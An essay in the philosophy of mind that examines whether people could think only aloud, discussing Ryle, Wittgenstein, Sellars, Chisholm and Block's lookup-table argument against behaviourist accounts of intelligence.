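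There are also many stages between speech and silence. A person may think aloud, under their breath, silently but with lip movements that a lip-reader could follow, or with their lips still. Ryle mentions a deaf person who thinks in manual signs and makes them behind his back when he wants privacy. If somebody peeped and saw the signs, we would still say he had been thinking. Ryle compares these choices to a writer's choice between ordinary and invisible ink, which doesn't affect how good the argument is.

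Nor is silence enough for thought, as the jingle that runs idly through someone's head shows, so all four combinations occur:

| | Aloud or on paper | Silently |
|---|---|---|
| With thought | A pupil multiplies 27 by 14 on paper | She takes the same steps in her head |
| Without thought | A delirious man babbles | A jingle runs through his head |

Ryle correctly concludes that what makes speech thoughtful is independent of what makes it public or private, but this conclusion is only about silent speech. Someone who believes that thought requires a certain kind of brain activity or experience can accept all four cases and say that this activity or experience is present in the top row and missing from the bottom one.

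Speaking or writing an argument does make a practical difference. Ryle notes that such arguments tend to be less slapdash because others criticise them.

### The regress

Perhaps what makes speech or action thoughtful is an act of thought that came before it. Ryle calls this view the "intellectualist legend". According to it, a person who acts intelligently first considers a suitable rule or truth and then puts it into practice, so that a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle objects that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rules for them. A witty person cannot say how she makes up jokes, and people reasoned well long before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning. But his main objection is that the view leads to an infinite regress:

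1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier, intelligent act of considering what to do guides it.
2. Considering what to do is itself an act, which people can perform intelligently or stupidly.
3. So an intelligent act of considering needs another intelligent act of considering before it.
4. That act needs another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could ever begin such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
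6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The pupil who worked aloud sensibly split 14 into 10 and 4. According to the legend, she must first have considered a rule, such as that it is easier to multiply by 10 and by 4 than by 14. But it was also sensible to consider that rule rather than an irrelevant one. By the same reasoning, she must first have considered which rule to consider, and so on without end, so she could never have started. She would also still have to apply the rule sensibly. Ryle remarks that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by endorsing the principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war.

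The argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that every intelligent act needs an earlier act of considering. It does not rule out planning, which Ryle agrees chess players often do, or unspoken processing, because step 2 is not true of most such processing. When the pupil recalls that four sevens are 28, whatever her brain does to produce the number is neither clever nor stupid. It works or it fails, and nothing intelligent has to come before it. Every intelligent act could depend on processing of this kind without a regress.

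The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* describes how some of Ryle's recent opponents rely on this gap. John Bengson and Marc Moffett suggest that something can trigger a state of knowledge appropriately without the triggering being intelligent. Jason Stanley holds that what we know can inform what we do without deliberation. Julia Tanney, who wrote the entry, objects that this leaves the success of the action as mysterious as before. She also doubts that a process that merely happens in us, like digestion, could be thinking, since thinking is something people do well or badly.

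Her first objection is fair if the opponent says only that there is a guiding state and that something triggers it. It is weaker against an account of how a particular process works. In a mechanical adding machine, the units wheel pushes the tens wheel on by one each time the units wheel passes 9. No rule about carrying is consulted, yet the movement of the wheels explains why the sums come out right. Her second objection may well be correct, but it shows only that unspoken processing is not itself thinking. Thinking could still depend on such processing.

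### The clown and the clumsy man

Ryle needs to say what separates sense from babble if no earlier act of thought does. His best-known example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him, and without hurting himself. Ryle says the audience applauds the fall it sees, not a second performance in the clown's head. A camera could not record the clown's skill separately from his fall, because a skill is a disposition and not an event, visible or hidden.

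We have to look beyond a single performance to find out whether it was skilful. Ryle says that when a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we can tell whether he was lucky by watching what he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If a good marksman misses his next shot, his later ones will probably land closer to the centre, and he can tell the man beside him how to allow for the wind. Spectators attribute a drunk's brilliant chess move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't explain the move or describe the threat to his own king.

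Similar evidence separates a reasoner from a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" at the right moment. The reasoner can answer an objection she has never heard, put an obscure point more clearly, and avoid an inference that would be easy to refute. The parrot can do none of this, so we do not need to look for a silent argument in the reasoner to tell them apart.

But a skilled clown might really trip one night, at just the right moment, and the fall would look perfect. He has the same skill as when he falls on purpose, so his skill cannot be what makes this fall an accident. Ryle sees that we must ask both whether a marksman has the skill and whether he used it. He says that words such as "careful" are partly about what someone is doing now and partly about what he is ready to do. A careful driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey, but he is ready for one, and this shows in how he handles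 the controls. Likewise, if a child had run into the ring, the clown could have stopped himself if he was falling on purpose, but not if he had really tripped.

This is a good way to tell the two falls apart, but something must explain why the clown could have stopped himself on one night and not on the other. Presumably his brain was controlling his muscles in the first fall and not in the second. That control is unspoken processing, though it is nothing like a silent commentary. Ryle claims that a man talking sense need not differ physiologically from one who is gabbling, just as a bird flying south need not differ physiologically from one that is migrating. This is hard to believe if it means that two men could have identical brains and surroundings, yet only one could answer the next question.

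A more general form of this objection is that every disposition needs a basis. A sleeping woman who knows French and a sleeping man who does not may look the same, but something about them must already differ, or it would be a miracle that only she can answer in French when they wake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Ryle's reply to people who think "This wire conducts electricity" could be true only if some hidden process were going on. We often know that a wire conducts without having discovered any such process. Discovering one would only entitle us to make predictions we already make, and we would have inferred the process from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Ryle adds that if our ordinary inferences need hidden "rails" to run on, then the inference to the rails will need rails of its own.

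Ryle is right that people can know that a wire conducts, or that a woman speaks French, without knowing what goes on inside. But finding the basis of a disposition can teach us more. Physicists who know how electrons move through metals can explain why good conductors of electricity are usually good conductors of heat as well, which nobody could work out just from the fact that a wire conducts. Ryle's reply therefore shows that we can attribute a disposition without knowing its basis, but not that there is no basis or that the basis never matters.

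Ryle later came to think he had said too little about people who think without doing anything others can witness. His example was *Le Penseur* ("The Thinker"), Rodin's statue of a man sitting on a rock with his chin in his hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle allowed that such a man might be murmuring geometrical phrases to himself, but thought this described him as poorly as "writing seven letters" describes a statesman signing a peace treaty. The statesman ends the war by writing his name, without performing a second act. Similarly, the thinker murmurs the phrases to see whether they will lead him to a proof. Another man could run through the same phrases idly, so the difference between thought and babble needs the same explanation whether people are silent or speaking.

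### People who can only think aloud

In a two-sentence remark in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks us to imagine people who could only think aloud, and adds in brackets that there are people who can only read aloud. He explains in the surrounding remarks why he did not find this difficult to imagine.

Wittgenstein asks his reader to say something like "This pen is blunt, but it will do" while thinking it, then to say it without thinking, and finally to think it without the words. It is not clear how to do the last of these. A woman writing a letter might test the point of her pen, make a face and carry on with a gesture of resignation, and an onlooker could then say that she had thought the pen would do. But she can also say the words and mean them without making the face or the gesture, or doing anything else.

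He then asks the reader to say a sentence with understanding, and then to leave out the words and do only what accompanied them. We can do something like this with a song by repeating the movements and breathing that went with singing it expressively, but there seems to be nothing left to do when we take the words out of a sentence. Wittgenstein concludes that thinking is not a process that gives life to speech and could be detached from it, the way the Devil in a German story takes a man's shadow from the ground.

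The test works well against a silent commentary, which a person could continue after she stopped talking. But being unable to do something on its own does not show that it was not happening. A woman keeps her balance as she walks, and she cannot do that balancing without taking the steps. Unspoken processing could be related to speech in the same way.

Wittgenstein holds that we can see a whole thought in a flash only in the sense in which we can jot it down in a few words or pencil strokes. If so, people who could only think aloud could also have thoughts that seem to come too quickly for words. One of them might cry "The ladder!" and then spend a minute explaining how to get the cat off the roof. They would not have to talk all the time either. Wittgenstein asks whether someone who takes a measurement in the middle of a train of thought, without saying anything to himself, has interrupted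 the thought. It would be odd to say that he has. So "only aloud" should rule out talking silently to oneself but allow for thinking that shows in what people do.

The psychologist William James quoted the recollection of a man called Ballard, who was deaf and did not speak, that before he learned to write he had asked himself how the world came into being. This seems to be evidence that thoughts can come before any language. Wittgenstein wonders how Ballard could be sure that these words correctly translated a wordless thought. He says he does not know what to conclude from the memory, though he does not accuse Ballard of misremembering. His caution seems right because it is hard to recognise so abstract a question in anything a child does. It would be out of place if Ballard had remembered thinking that dinner was late, since he could have shown that thought by going to look in the kitchen.

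### People who only ever talk silently

The reverse case is a people who never speak an audible language but talk to themselves in their imagination. Wittgenstein argues that it does not follow from our sometimes doing this that a people could always do it, because what happens sometimes could not necessarily happen always. For example, people sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody had ever obeyed one, orders would have no purpose.

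This reply does not yet favour either people, because someone might object to thinking aloud in the same way. The difference is that silent speech depends on public speech in a way that public speech does not depend on silent speech. We judge that a man talks to himself by what he tells us and by the rest of his behaviour, and we say it only of someone who can talk in the ordinary sense, not of a parrot or a gramophone. The silent people never tell anyone anything. We can question people who think aloud and watch what they do, without ever needing to find out about any silent speech.

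It does not help to say that the silent people do exactly what I do when I talk to myself. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We originally told the time by the position of the sun in the sky, which nobody on the sun could do, so we would still have to say what "the same time" meant there.

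If an illness took away everyone's speech tomorrow, people could presumably still talk to themselves silently, because they had already learned a language. It is less clear whether their grandchildren could. If the survivors never wrote or made signs, the grandchildren would have nobody to learn words from, though they might be born with a language already in their heads. Wittgenstein considers the similar idea that God might suddenly give a parrot understanding, and comments that it is important that he had to imagine a deity. The need for a deity makes the idea far-fetched, but the idea still makes sense.

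Suppose one of these grandchildren checks her fourteen sheep every evening and goes searching whenever one is missing. We would have good reason to say that she keeps track of the number, but not that she does so in words. An instrument might find the same pattern in her brain that it finds in ordinary people counting silently. This would be some evidence that she uses silent words, provided the pattern means the same thing in someone who has never spoken.

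So Wittgenstein has not shown that there could not be people who talk only silently. His asymmetry survives in a weaker form, because we could use ordinary means to recognise people who think aloud but would need a theory of the brain to recognise people who talk only silently. That is a problem for anyone who believes that public words get their meaning from silent ones, since on that view the silent people should be the simpler case.

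### Did silent reading begin in the Middle Ages?

Ryle supports his claim that keeping our thoughts to ourselves is a sophisticated accomplishment by saying that people did not learn to read silently until the Middle Ages. This was the standard view when he wrote. In 1927, the classicist Josef Balogh had argued that silent reading was rare throughout antiquity. The standard view relied heavily on a passage in which Augustine describes Bishop Ambrose reading with his eyes on the page and his tongue still, as if this were strange.

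Knox (1968), in *Silent Reading in Antiquity*, showed that this was wrong, at least for short documents. In Euripides' play *Hippolytus*, Theseus finds a letter tied to his dead wife's hand, reads it while the chorus sings, and then cries out at its contents. In a comedy by Aristophanes, a character reads a stolen oracle to himself while calling for more wine. A riddle from another Greek comedy describes voiceless children who speak to people far away, though bystanders cannot hear them. The answer is a letter, whose children are the letters of the alphabet. The riddle would have made no sense to an audience that had never seen anyone read silently. Knox also notes that Augustine himself read silently at the moment of his conversion.

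These three examples come from plays, which may not be a reliable guide to ordinary life, so Burnyeat points to the scholar Ptolemy, who says plainly that people read silently when they are concentrating hard. In *Toward a Sociology of Reading in Classical Antiquity*, Johnson concludes that silent reading was neither difficult nor unusual for educated people in the ancient world, though he insists that reading aloud was central in some settings.

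The historian Paul Saenger continued to defend a medieval origin for silent reading, arguing that ancient readers had to sound out their texts because scribes left no spaces between words. McCutcheon (2015), in *Silent Reading in Antiquity and the Future History of the Book*, answers that Thais read silently without such spaces. McCutcheon adds that the Romans put dots between words for a few centuries and then gave them up, which would be odd if they had needed them to read silently. Gavrilov, in *Techniques of reading in classical antiquity*, accepts that the unbroken script probably slowed ancient readers somewhat, but denies that it prevented them from reading silently or aloud.

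Ryle's date was therefore wrong by well over a thousand years, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that people can reason aloud and that they have to learn to do it silently, and the history of reading could not have established either premise. People who always read aloud might still think silently. Scholars also agree that the Greeks and Romans often read literary books aloud, and nobody thinks they understood Homer less because of it.

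The research on reading matters more to Wittgenstein's comparison with people who can only read aloud. According to McCutcheon, Gavrilov cites modern psychological evidence that reading aloud fluently depends on looking ahead silently. The Roman teacher Quintilian observed that a reader must say one group of words while his eyes are on the next. So someone who reads aloud fluently takes in words before she says them, even if she never talks to herself. The same is probably true of thinking aloud, since a speaker usually finishes a long sentence grammatically, which requires keeping track of how it began.

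## Sellars's speakers who think only out loud

Wittgenstein mentioned people who could only think aloud but did not say what their thinking would consist of. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, gave a detailed answer he called verbal behaviourism. On this view, having the thought that p occur to you is, in the primary sense, saying "p", where p stands for any sentence, such as "It is raining". In a secondary sense, it is having a short-term propensity to say "p".

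So when a woman looks out of the window and says "It's raining", her saying it is her thinking it, not a report of an earlier thought. If a baby is asleep beside her and she keeps quiet, she has the thought in the secondary sense, because she is ready to say the words and something stops her. Sellars suggests that she stays quiet because she is not in a "thinking-out-loud frame of mind". To explain this, a theorist could imagine a general on-off switch that becomes part of a child's "wiring diagram" when he learns to keep his thoughts to himself.

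The switch might explain how a three-year-old who says everything becomes a six-year-old who can sit quietly through a lesson, but it does not explain tact. On a bus, the six-year-old says "Look, a dog!" and keeps quiet about the fat man in front of her. A general switch would let both remarks out or hold both back. To hold back only one, something in her must tell them apart before she speaks, which requires unspoken processing that depends on what the remarks mean.

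Sellars uses "say" narrowly, for candid, spontaneous remarks, as when someone hears a crash and says "There's a burglar in the next room". The word ordinarily also covers promising, warning and lying, which people do on purpose. The person who hears the crash can decide to go and look, but she cannot decide to think that a burglar is there. If all speech were deliberate, thoughts like this one could not be speech. Pondering aloud whether to call the police is an action made up of remarks that are not themselves actions.

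Sellars calls verbal behaviourism "radically oversimplified" and says that he does not intend it as an adequate account of thinking. He thought that a detailed psychology would have to mention inner episodes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes him as accepting private episodes that people can know about directly. He uses the simple model to explain meaning. If we can explain what it is for words to have meaning, refer to things and be true by mentioning only talk and its surroundings, then words do not need to get their meaning from something behind the talk.

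### Lightning, so thunder soon

An obvious objection is that thinking aloud involves knowing the meaning of what one says, and merely producing sounds does not. A parrot can produce the sounds "two and two make four". Sellars answers that the thinker has no silent knowledge running alongside her words. Her remarks fit together with one another and with the situation in a way that the parrot's do not. He describes three ways in which they fit:

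1. In a language entry transition, a speaker responds in words to something she perceives, or to certain states of herself.
2. In an intra-linguistic move, she passes from some sentences to others that follow from them, and avoids combinations that break the rules of logic.
3. In a language departure transition, she passes from words such as "I will now raise my hand" to raising her hand.

Sellars gives "Lightning, so shortly thunder" as an example of what a child can eventually say. Suppose a woman sees a flash over the hills and says "Lightning", which is an entry transition. She then says "so thunder soon" and "The dog hates thunder, so I'll bring him in", which are both intra-linguistic moves. Finally she fetches the dog, which is a departure transition.

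We would doubt that she meant anything by her words if these connections were missing. A lightning detector with a recorded voice could play the word "Lightning" at the right moments, but it could not add that thunder was coming or that a storm thirty miles off would probably be too far away to hear. If she said "Lightning" correctly but was equally willing to add "so no thunder", she would not have grasped what lightning is. And if she often said "I'll bring him in" and then sat still, though nothing prevented her, we would wonder whether she understood what announcing a plan means.

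Sellars thinks the combinations of words a speaker avoids matter more than the ones she produces. If Tom were disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining" even when his life depended on the weather, it would be absurd to describe his other noises as statements that it is not raining.

Saying what a word means, then, is saying what job it does. An English speaker learns from "'Und' in German means and" that "und" does roughly what "and" does in English. The sentence does not link the German word to an object called its meaning. Sellars compares words to pieces in a game. We could recognise a bishop in a strange chess set by how the players moved it, whatever its shape, and we can also say that bishops are more like castles than like knights. Sameness of meaning therefore comes in degrees and depends on which parts of the job matter for the purpose at hand. Understanding comes in degrees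 too. A child who knows only that thunder follows lightning has learned part of the job of "lightning", and a meteorologist has learned much more.

On Sellars's view, the woman can make these moves without first knowing the rules for them. Tripodi explains in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* that requiring a learner to know the rules first would lead to a regress much like Ryle's. The learner would need another language in which to grasp them, and would have had to learn that language in the same way. Sellars's solution is what he calls pattern-governed behaviour. A child's parents know that people ought to say "red" of red things. They encourage him when he does and discourage him when he does not, until he conforms to the rule without having any idea of it. He learns only later to talk about words and to correct other people and himself.

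This is a good reply to the claim that public words need private meanings to make them meaningful. But the three kinds of move describe what a speaker does without explaining how she does it. Before she could say "Lightning", something in her had to distinguish the flash from a car's headlights.

### The myth of Jones

Eighteen years earlier, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars had told a story about how people might come to believe in such inner goings-on. He imagines prehistoric people, "our Rylean ancestors" (after Gilbert Ryle), whose language describes only public things. They can still say that a man would eat if someone offered him food, what a word means, and whether a statement is true. But they have no concept of a thought as something that happens inside a person.

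One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that his neighbours act intelligently both when they talk their way through a task and when they say nothing. One woman mends a net while muttering "over, under, pull", for example, and another mends hers just as well in silence. Jones suggests that inner episodes, which he calls thoughts, produce the intelligent behaviour in both cases. He models thoughts on spoken remarks, so they have meanings and are about things, and he takes remarks to be the last stage of a process that begins with thoughts. When a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones holds that the real cause of his eating is the thought, not the spoken words.

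Jones calls these episodes "inner speech", by which he means unspoken processing rather than silent speech. His theory involves no hidden tongue or sounds, and he does not yet have even the concept of a mental image. He describes the processing by what it is about because he does not know what it is made of. Sellars allows that it might turn out to be brain activity.

Ryle objected to treating dispositions as hidden events. Sellars agrees that wood can be flammable without secretly burning. But air that looks still contains molecules in constant motion, and it is no mistake to believe in them. He says thoughts are in people the way molecular collisions are in a gas. He also suspects that Ryle's account is circular, because we seem to need the idea of thinking to explain what makes behaviour intelligent.

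In the last part of the story, Jones teaches his theory to the others. Tom concludes from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain, and Dick learns to draw the same conclusion about himself. Then, when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the statement and frowns if it does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour.

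Sellars does not explain very well why this training should work, but Rosenthal (2025) offers an explanation in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*. When it is appropriate for Dick to say "It's raining", it is almost always appropriate for him to say "I think it's raining" too. Once he has the concept of a thought, he can pass from one to the other by habit, without studying his own behaviour.

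Jones's neighbours have silent thoughts all along without knowing it, whereas people who think only aloud would have none to discover. Verbal behaviourism is roughly the theory that Jones's neighbours might have held about themselves before he came along. It would have left them unable to explain the behaviour of the woman who mends her net in silence.

### What they could not do

In a village whose people never acquired the switch, it would be very hard to keep secrets. A card player would announce that he had two kings, and a thief would have to plan his burglary out of earshot. The thief could prepare a lie there too, but if the truth occurred to him while he was telling it to his neighbours, he would say the truth aloud. But being unable to keep secrets would not stop the villagers from understanding a recipe, a proof or a piece of bad news.

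The villagers could not rehearse silently either. Most people sometimes try out a sentence in their heads before they say it. A villager would say "The bridge is closed, no, the ford is", and her neighbours would hear both attempts. The villagers might need a signal to show which version they stood by. Mathematicians working at a blackboard also rub out lines in public, and they don't understand the proof any less for it.

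It is harder to deny that these speakers have unvoiced suspicions. Suppose a villager finds her ladder gone and suspects her neighbour. If she thinks only aloud, she will say so. But she can say only one thing at a time, and while she is saying "The ladder's gone" she may already be looking towards his house. If someone interrupts her to ask about the weather, she still suspects her neighbour while she answers. Sellars himself points out that people make far too few candid remarks to account for all the cases in which we would say that a person is thinking.

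The villager can still have her suspicion if we treat it as a readiness to say "He took it", to lock her shed and to be surprised if the ladder turns up behind it. She would have this readiness while silent, without forming silent sentences. Without any such readiness, she could not follow even a short story about a theft, because she would have no expectations as she heard each new sentence.

### The listener who says nothing

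Verbal behaviourism is a theory about speakers, but understanding what one is told is mostly a matter of listening. Gauker (2026) observes that Sellars thought he could explain linguistic meaning without addressing communication between people. This leaves a gap in explaining how his speakers understand what others tell them.

Suppose the woman who saw the flash says "Lightning, so thunder soon" to her husband, who says nothing. If thinking were only saying, he would have had no thought about her remark. He would not understand it until he answered, so he would have to start answering before he understood it. This is hard to believe, because even the first word of a sensible answer has to suit the remark.

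Much more plausibly, he understood her because he was ready to say suitable things. If she had asked whether the dog would be frightened, he would have said yes. Verbal behaviourism can count this readiness as thinking in its secondary sense. But readiness is not overt speech, so the theory has already gone beyond overt speech to explain how he understood her while eating his soup.

The definition also needs to change because it counts a readiness to say "p" as thinking that p, and a listener may understand a sentence without believing it. If the husband knows that his wife often mistakes headlights for lightning, he is not ready to say "Thunder soon" candidly. He is more likely to say "That was a car". A parrot, on the other hand, might be ready to repeat her exact words without understanding any of them. Understanding her must therefore be something like a readiness to make many moves with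 the sentence: to say what would follow if it were true, what would show that it was false, and why someone who believed it would bring the dog in.

Like the reader who reaches "fell", the husband can now answer questions that he could not have answered a second earlier. The dog heard his wife too, so something must have changed in the husband that did not change in the dog. Sellars says that the classical idea of thoughts as inner events comes from trying to relate changes in people's dispositions to changes in underlying states that are not dispositions. He adds that thoughts, considered apart from their functions, are processes in the nervous system.

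The husband might try to keep everything public by murmuring "She expects thunder, so the dog will be frightened" as he listened. This would put more of his thinking into words, but he would still need to get from her sentence to his first murmur. Writing a note would not help because, like Turing's clerk, he would still have to read it.

He needs the unspoken processing that makes him ready, but none of this shows that he needs silent speech or an experience of understanding. He may think no words and feel nothing except the heat of the soup. Verbal behaviourists could still say that his understanding consists in the readiness, not in the processing that produces it.

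### Whether speech needs a thought behind it

Contrary to verbal behaviourism, Roderick Chisholm holds in *The Primacy of the Intentional* that we should explain what words refer to by what thoughts are about. Philosophers call this aboutness of thoughts intentionality. On his view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

Chisholm and Sellars argued about this in letters they published in 1958. Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both rejected the idea that we could translate talk of thinking and believing into pure descriptions of behaviour. But Chisholm held that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, and that without thoughts nothing would be about anything. He suggested that if Jones's neighbours reflected a little on their own statements about what words mean, they would see that these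 statements already implied something about the speakers' thoughts.

Rosenthal replies that the implication seems obvious to us only because we have all absorbed Jones's theory that speech expresses thought. He agrees with Chisholm that every meaningful remark expresses a thought and that the thought comes first, but he denies that we must therefore understand thoughts before we can understand speech. Physical objects consist of particles, but people knew about objects long before they knew about particles. In the same way, thoughts may come before remarks even though we learn what a thought is from remarks.

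Sellars can accept all this, since Jones too holds that speech begins with inner episodes. But it is a serious objection to taking verbal behaviourism literally, because if every meaningful utterance of "Lightning" expresses an earlier thought, nobody can think only aloud.

Part of the case against Chisholm comes from Wittgenstein's argument about the picture of a cube. Brandt explains in *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking* that a mental image accompanying the word "red" could not give the word a meaning, because a speaker could apply the image, like the word, in different ways. Brandt concludes that, for Sellars, we mention a person's thoughts to explain why she said something, not to explain what she said.

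Chisholm could answer that a thought is not an image or any other kind of sign, so it does not need interpreting. Brandt accepts that thoughts differ from signs in this way. The argument therefore does not refute Chisholm, but he still has to explain what makes a given thought a thought about horses. If he says that it simply is about horses, he has moved the puzzle from words to thoughts. Sellars can say that both words and thoughts get their content from how they connect perception, inference and action, which at least begins to explain it.

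Whether a thought must come before each remark is a separate question, and partly a factual one. Something certainly happens in the woman between the flash and the word "Lightning". Rosenthal notes that a single inner state can cause both an action and a remark about its goal. If the flash put her into a state that could have sent her running silently for the dog, that state already functioned as a thought before she spoke. But we can imagine someone who would go for the dog only after hearing herself say "Lightning, so thunder soon". She would still need unspoken processing to recognise the flash, but we would have much less reason to say she had first thought it all through silently. Rosenthal's claim is plausible for most people, who can clearly act on such a state without speaking, but it is less clear that it must be true of every possible speaker.

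### Whether we can imagine such people

In *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, Triplett and deVries debate whether human beings could ever have lived as Jones's neighbours do. Triplett finds this incredible. In his telling, these people felt hungry for generations and noticed that those who had not eaten hunted harder, but it never occurred to them that hunger was something they felt. Then Jones found that one plant stopped him hunting even when he had not eaten and another made him hunt just after a meal, and he worked out that something inside him must be responsible.

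Willem deVries replies that lightning has always caught people's attention, though for most of history they had no concept of electricity. A feeling can lead someone to food without her thinking about the feeling. If a man hunted eagerly after a large meal, his neighbours could say he was acting as if he had not eaten.

Triplett then describes a man in love with a woman who has rejected him. Too ashamed to tell anyone, he spends weeks silently making plans and imagining conversations with her. Triplett argues that the man would surely notice something like speech going on inside him, which is all that Jones discovered. DeVries thinks the man could see himself as pulled toward her by her beauty and away by the shame of rejection, ready to run to her one moment and to hide the next. He might even believe that the conversations really took place in another world, as people in some cultures have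 believed about dreams.

The comparison with dreams is strained, because the lover is awake and can see that he is alone. Triplett nevertheless concedes that neither side wins the argument about thoughts, since he may be failing to imagine a very different way of life. He does not concede this about sensations, because hunger, unlike a thought, is not about anything, and so there is nothing a person could mistake for part of the world in the way he might mistake what he is thinking of.

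The lover is a problem for Jones's neighbours, who think silently without knowing it, but not for the villagers who think only aloud. A rejected lover among those villagers would make his plans out loud and would have no silent conversations to overlook. He would still feel hungry, but verbal behaviourism is a theory of thoughts, and Sellars treats sensations separately.

A more practical difficulty is how the villagers' children would learn to speak. Tripodi objects that Sellars's picture of parents rewarding the right sounds does not fit what psychologists now know. He cites Paul Bloom's work on children of about fourteen months, which indicates that learning even a simple word takes complex conceptual and social abilities, including some grasp of other people's minds. Peter Olen thinks that Sellars's whole account of meaning depends on behaviourism being true. That seems too pessimistic,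 because the three kinds of move could still give words their meaning even if children learn to make them in some other way.

Tripodi defends the myth by allowing Jones's neighbours to have this grasp of minds without being aware of it. The same answer would work for the villagers, but it would make their thinking less public than it first appeared. If Bloom is right, a child must understand a good deal about the people around her before she can say her first words, and none of that understanding can consist in thinking aloud.

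## When the same answers come from different inner workings

If understanding a remark means being ready to answer all sorts of questions about it, then anything ready to give the same answers should understand it equally well. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle invented cases that seem to show otherwise. Block imagines a machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table, and Searle imagines himself following rules for Chinese symbols that mean nothing to him. Block's machine and Searle would both answer as a fluent speaker does. The two philosophers think something is missing in these cases, but they disagree about what it is.

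### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and printing a stock question about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stronger view, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed woman who cannot reply still has this capacity, and so does a clever man who plays the fool. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

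Only a finite number of different conversations can be typed in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers writes one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to every remark that could come next, and so on, enough to fill the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations on tape. It finds the one that matches what the other person has typed so far, prints the next reply and waits.

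If someone asks this machine for 27 × 14, it prints "378" because a programmer put that number on the tape. It prints "405" for 27 × 15 for the same reason. A teacher can use questions like these to catch a pupil who has only learned a jingle, but they would not catch the machine, because the programmers anticipated them all.

Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
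2. A lookup machine could have that capacity.
3. A lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity.
5. Nothing is wrong with the machine's replies, including those it would have given to other remarks, so what disqualifies it must be the way it produces them.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. This rules out one way of producing replies, but it does not require all intelligent beings to produce them in the same way. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. If psychologists found that Martian minds worked on quite different principles from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that Martians were not intelligent. He says that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps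 involves applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. He does not mention silent speech or experience as things the machine needs.

Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent, which he supports by saying that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He gives a more helpful example in Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. We take Jones for a genius until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. We usually judge intelligence by performance, but we also accept that a performance can mislead us about whose intelligence produced it. The argument also applies to understanding, because the machine matches strings of letters and would work the same way if the letters meant nothing.

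### How large the table would be

Suppose that the other person uses only 1,000 different words and types 100 of them in all, about as many as a short paragraph contains. There are 1,000 possibilities for the first word, each of which could precede any of 1,000 second words, and so on. The number of possible input histories is

1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

and the machine needs a reply for each of them. Its own words do not add to the number, because it has only one reply at each point. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the number of histories passes that figure at the twenty-seventh word.

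Most of these histories are gibberish, and the programmers could answer all the gibberish with "What?", but a huge number of histories would remain. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, which is equivalent to 32 equally likely choices for each word instead of 1,000. That still leaves 32¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, histories of 100 words.

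Shieber also calculates the longest spoken conversation a table could cover if it filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. At 200 words a minute, the limit is about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only about half a second, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations. A machine that size would also be much too large to retrieve its replies in time, and when Shieber accounts for the speed of light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A table a mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

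A table covering an hour of typed conversation would be far larger. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer remarks and estimates about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries for fifty exchanges. No language model could contain such a table, though it might still resemble one in more limited ways.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

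The lookup machine is therefore physically impossible, at least if the laws of physics are roughly as we believe. Block replies that his argument requires only that we can describe the machine without contradiction. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes him even if nobody ever draws one. Likewise, if someone says that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, a logically possible machine with that capacity but no intelligence refutes her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that she can perhaps respond only by denying that the machine is logically possible or by saying that it would be intelligent.

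The physical impossibility of Block's table is a much better reply to the charge that good answers are poor evidence, because nothing that talks sensibly for an hour in our universe can be using such a table. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who think Turing meant only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, not that it would be thinking in every conceivable universe.

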